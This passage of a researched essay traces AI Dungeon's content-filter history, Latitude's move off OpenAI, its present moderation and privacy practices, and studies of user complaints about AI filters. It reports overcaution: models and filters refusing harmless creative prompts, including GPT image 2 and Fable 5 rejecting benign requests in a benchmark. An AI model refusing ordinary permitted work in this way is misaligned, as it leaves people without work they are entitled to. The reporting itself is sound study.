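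In AI Dungeon's 2023 apology, Latitude says it ended manual review because players objected. But players had been objecting since April, and by Latitude's own account OpenAI had required the reviews. The timing suggests that OpenAI dropped the requirement as part of the August agreement, though neither company has confirmed this. Players' text still had to pass OpenAI's filter, so players gained privacy from Latitude's staff but not necessarily from OpenAI.

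### Leaving OpenAI

Latitude then began moving the game away from OpenAI. According to Latitude's *What is Griffin?*, the free model, Griffin, now runs on GPT-J, which comes from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models for anyone to download. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has about 29 times as many. Latitude warns that Griffin can be unpredictable and may need more retries or editing than other models.

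An undated Latitude roadmap that looks back on "a rollercoaster of a year" lists the new Griffin and the return of publishing and search among recent changes. Latitude also planned a new Dragon model and a viewer that would show players exactly what text the game sent to the AI. Players had no such viewer in the spring of 2021 and had to work out for themselves where their stories were being sent.

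By the time of the apology, Latitude had changed its primary AI supplier, which it did not name, and no longer relied on a single supplier. It had also parted with employees and consultants whose advice it regretted following. Latitude maintained that some of what happened had been outside its control, but accepted responsibility for its choice of partners. It said players now "rarely have issues" with the filters, but gave no figures.

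### The Walls Approach

Latitude announced its present policy, the Walls Approach, in 2022. Under this policy, Latitude tries to stop the model from writing prohibited content and does not punish players whose stories reach the limit. This addresses an objection in *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) that the 2021 system made players responsible for text Latitude's own algorithm had helped write.

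According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the game generates several possible replies to each action and shows the player one that passes the filter. An error message appears only if none passes. The replies all continue the same story, so the filter's mistakes on them aren't independent. If they were, a filter that wrongly rejected one harmless reply in 20 would reject all three replies to an action only once in 8,000 actions. But in a story about a mother and her children, the words that wrongly trigger the filter will probably be in every reply, so the method helps least with some of the stories that caused trouble in 2021.

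Generating several replies also gives rule-breaking text more chances to get past the filter. If all three replies break the rules and the filter misses one such passage in 20, the chance that at least one gets through is about one in seven (1 − 0.95³), again assuming independent mistakes. Latitude doesn't publish either error rate or the number of replies it generates.

The filter is meant to block only content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying sexual exploitation of children", according to Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?*. That is narrower than in April 2021, when players found that it also blocked stories about bestiality. Players control other adult content through a separate setting. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* compares its three levels, Safe, Moderate and Mature, to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. The game starts on Safe, and players must confirm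 that they are at least 18 to choose Mature. Latitude introduced the levels after players said that the old safe mode still allowed uncomfortable scenes.

To apply the setting, Latitude sends the model's replies to another company, Hive, which returns a safety score. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately and nobody there looks at it. Players have to trust Latitude on this, and some will remember that the excerpts on 4chan came from a contractor several companies removed from the game.

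Published stories have stricter rules. Under Latitude's *Community Guidelines*, creators rate their work Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated, and they may publish explicit sex between consenting adults as Unrated. An AI tool checks the rating of each scenario, the starting point from which others play, and a creator who disagrees can ask for a human review. Some rules are as crude as a keyword list. For instance, any mention of a succubus makes a story at least Mature. But a mistake usually means a wrong age label, which is much less serious for the creator than a ban.

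These guidelines don't apply to private stories. Latitude promises never to moderate unpublished single-player content, and says that if the AI reaches one of its limits, "humans never review cases where this happens".

Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes an exception. When the filter for sexual content involving minors stops a story, players who think the filter made a mistake can press a button to continue. Doing so also sends the story "anonymously" for review so that Latitude can improve the filter.

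The two statements are compatible only if the reviewer is a program, or if "never" means "never without the player's permission". Latitude doesn't say who reviews the stories. A person seems more likely, since somebody usually has to judge whether a flag was right before a developer can correct the filter. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says staff read private text only when a player permits it for support or includes it in feedback on the AI. Pressing the button might count as feedback, but Latitude doesn't list it there, and a player who presses it mid-scene may only want the next passage. The 4chan leak also showed that a story without a username isn't necessarily anonymous.

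This is still a large improvement on April 2021. Players can now see that the filter has stopped them, decide whether to send the story, and go on playing without risking a ban. Latitude could remove the contradiction by adding the button to its list of exceptions.

### The players who left

Some players left AI Dungeon without waiting for an agreement. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction with AI, was announced on 28 April 2021, two days after Latitude began testing the filter. It opened in beta on 15 June with a fine-tuned EleutherAI model of 2.7 billion parameters, and a day later gave its top-tier subscribers a version of GPT-J. Latitude and its former players therefore both ended up using GPT-J, an open model.

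The 6,000 people who rushed to join NovelAI's Discord server were showing interest in a rival. Joining was free, so the number doesn't show that AI Dungeon lost subscriptions. CoreWeave, which rented computing power to NovelAI, later reported that NovelAI had 40,000 users after three months. But CoreWeave was advertising its own services, and the figure doesn't show how many of those users had played AI Dungeon. NovelAI offered encrypted storage, an obvious attraction for people who had just learned that outsiders could read their stories. NovelAI was also breached, and someone leaked its source code in October 2022.

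In April 2021, OpenAI could make Latitude act within days by threatening to withdraw GPT-3, because Latitude had no comparable alternative. Once GPT-J was available, a small company could offer AI fiction without OpenAI's permission, though with a much smaller model. OpenAI could still decide what its own models wrote, but if Altman meant his remark about the future of AI to apply to everyone's models, he had no way to enforce it.

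Latitude kept the ban on sexual content involving minors after it changed suppliers. It says it agreed with the rule, and it had been banning players for breaking it before OpenAI intervened. But it abandoned the way it had enforced the rule under pressure. OpenAI's threat therefore seems to have affected how Latitude enforced the rule more than the rule itself.

Suppliers can also restrict a model without monitoring anyone, by training it to refuse some requests. AI Dungeon players sometimes get an apology and a refusal to continue from the model. Latitude attributes these refusals to "censored training data", not its own filter. Changing suppliers freed Latitude from OpenAI's monitoring, but the models it uses can still refuse requests because of how they were trained.

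Other developers have also considered leaving OpenAI. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), which tested an AI game master, found that OpenAI's filters disrupted play for some participants, particularly in combat. It suggested running a private model and adding safeguards suited to the game.

Latitude still runs AI Dungeon in 2026 despite the departures, though it withdrew the game from the Steam store in March 2024. In August 2026 it opened a second product, Voyage, to the public. Voyage keeps track of inventory, health and relationships, which AI Dungeon originally left to the model's memory of recent text. r/AIDungeon seems to have lost its official role, since Latitude's community page doesn't list it.

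### OpenAI's later rules

The policy change that Latitude says OpenAI made in early 2021 doesn't appear in the change log of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023). The log has no entries between 12 March 2021, when OpenAI added requirements for particular uses, and 4 August, when it added information about generating code. OpenAI didn't add a "Content guidelines" section until 15 November, nearly seven months after Latitude's filter test. OpenAI may have changed its terms with Latitude privately, or in a document that the log doesn't cover.

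By February 2023 OpenAI's policy prohibited any content that exploits or harms children. It also disallowed "adult content", so a game like AI Dungeon would apparently have broken the rules even if every character in its sex scenes was an adult. In 2021, by contrast, OpenAI had exempted Latitude from its filter for sexual content. In November 2022 OpenAI had stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and it relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. It had discovered the AI Dungeon stories in much the same way.

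OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed the company's first two years of selling access to its models. OpenAI admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It had first focused on dangers it expected, such as political disinformation, and had limited the length of the model's output to guard against them. A pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI had since built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It noted that existing test data often did not cover erotic content.

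The account of slow responses fits AI Dungeon, but OpenAI doesn't name the game. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, and its examples are advertisements for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. In the post, OpenAI writes that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have, which makes it easier to believe Latitude's claim that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data.

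OpenAI also used its new classifiers to filter training data, so that later models would learn less of this material. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), describes the human work behind a moderation filter for OpenAI's GPT models in a Scientific American interview, *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Contract workers in Kenya read some of the worst material on the internet, along with text that OpenAI had prompted its own models to produce. Hao says the work traumatised them, as social media moderation had traumatised others. She doesn't mention AI Dungeon in the interview, and attributes the filter to OpenAI's plan to put its models in front of millions of people.

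### The same complaints elsewhere

App reviews give an idea of how common filter disputes have become. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025) used a language model to sort 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps by topic. They checked 4,353 reviews by hand and found their best method was right 91% of the time. They then read a sample of reviews from each topic.

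In the sample on content policy and censorship, 55% of the reviews expressed dissatisfaction and 28% were positive. Among reviews that mentioned filters, 77% expressed frustration. The most common complaint, at 29%, was that the app had blocked a harmless prompt. Another 23% objected to limits on mature or violent stories, while 6% complained that the filters let too much through. These figures are rough because the samples had a margin of error of ten percentage points, and the group that mentioned filters was even smaller.

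In a comparison of the two main app stores, the topic accounted for only 2.2% of reviews about AI features on Google Play and 5.5% on Apple's App Store. Reviewers who raised it gave low ratings, about 2.5 stars on average. Their main concern shifted over time from privacy to censorship, whereas AI Dungeon's players had raised both complaints in the same week.

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) studied Reddit users who described romantic relationships with AI companions. The researchers started with about 1.38 million posts and used keywords and language patterns to select those whose writers clearly described their own experience. This left 3,292 posts by 2,817 people in 24 communities, dating from July 2017 to August 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read samples to name the topics.

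About a quarter of the posts (25.7%) concerned platform governance, meaning the companies' rules, filters and policy decisions. Only 6% were mainly about a happy relationship. Many writers couldn't tell whether a company had tightened its filter or changed the underlying model, and some complained that they couldn't reach anyone at the company. Several switched services but kept using AI companions, much as some AI Dungeon players had moved to NovelAI.

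The odds that a post was about governance rose by 36% a year, but part of that increase could come from the arrival of communities that had always argued about filters. In 2017 all the posts came from the forum for the companion app Replika, whereas later years included forums for Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The statistical model used only the year as a predictor, so it can't separate this change in forums from growing concern among users of any one service.

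Character.AI also has to protect children who use the service. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, analysed discussions among 4,172 users on its official Discord server and found that half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17 and that most of the most engaged created their own characters. Lawsuits have linked the suicides of two minors to role-play with AI characters, and since 25 November 2025 Character.AI has not let users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. In 2021, Latitude's critics could ask which real person the filter protected. Character.AI's restriction is clearly meant to protect its young users, but it also takes away a form of play that many of its keenest users had embraced.

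Smaller studies of general-purpose assistants have found similar complaints. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 26 of 170 answers about users' frustrations concerned censorship, including blocked creative work. Only false information came up more often. Researchers interviewed for the University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* found that fiction writers complained when violence was blocked in historical and fantasy stories. One user stopped using the tool because they had grown so wary of arbitrary warnings.

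False positives have continued with more capable models. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested current AI systems on designing interactive stories. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and rejected them again when researchers repeated them.
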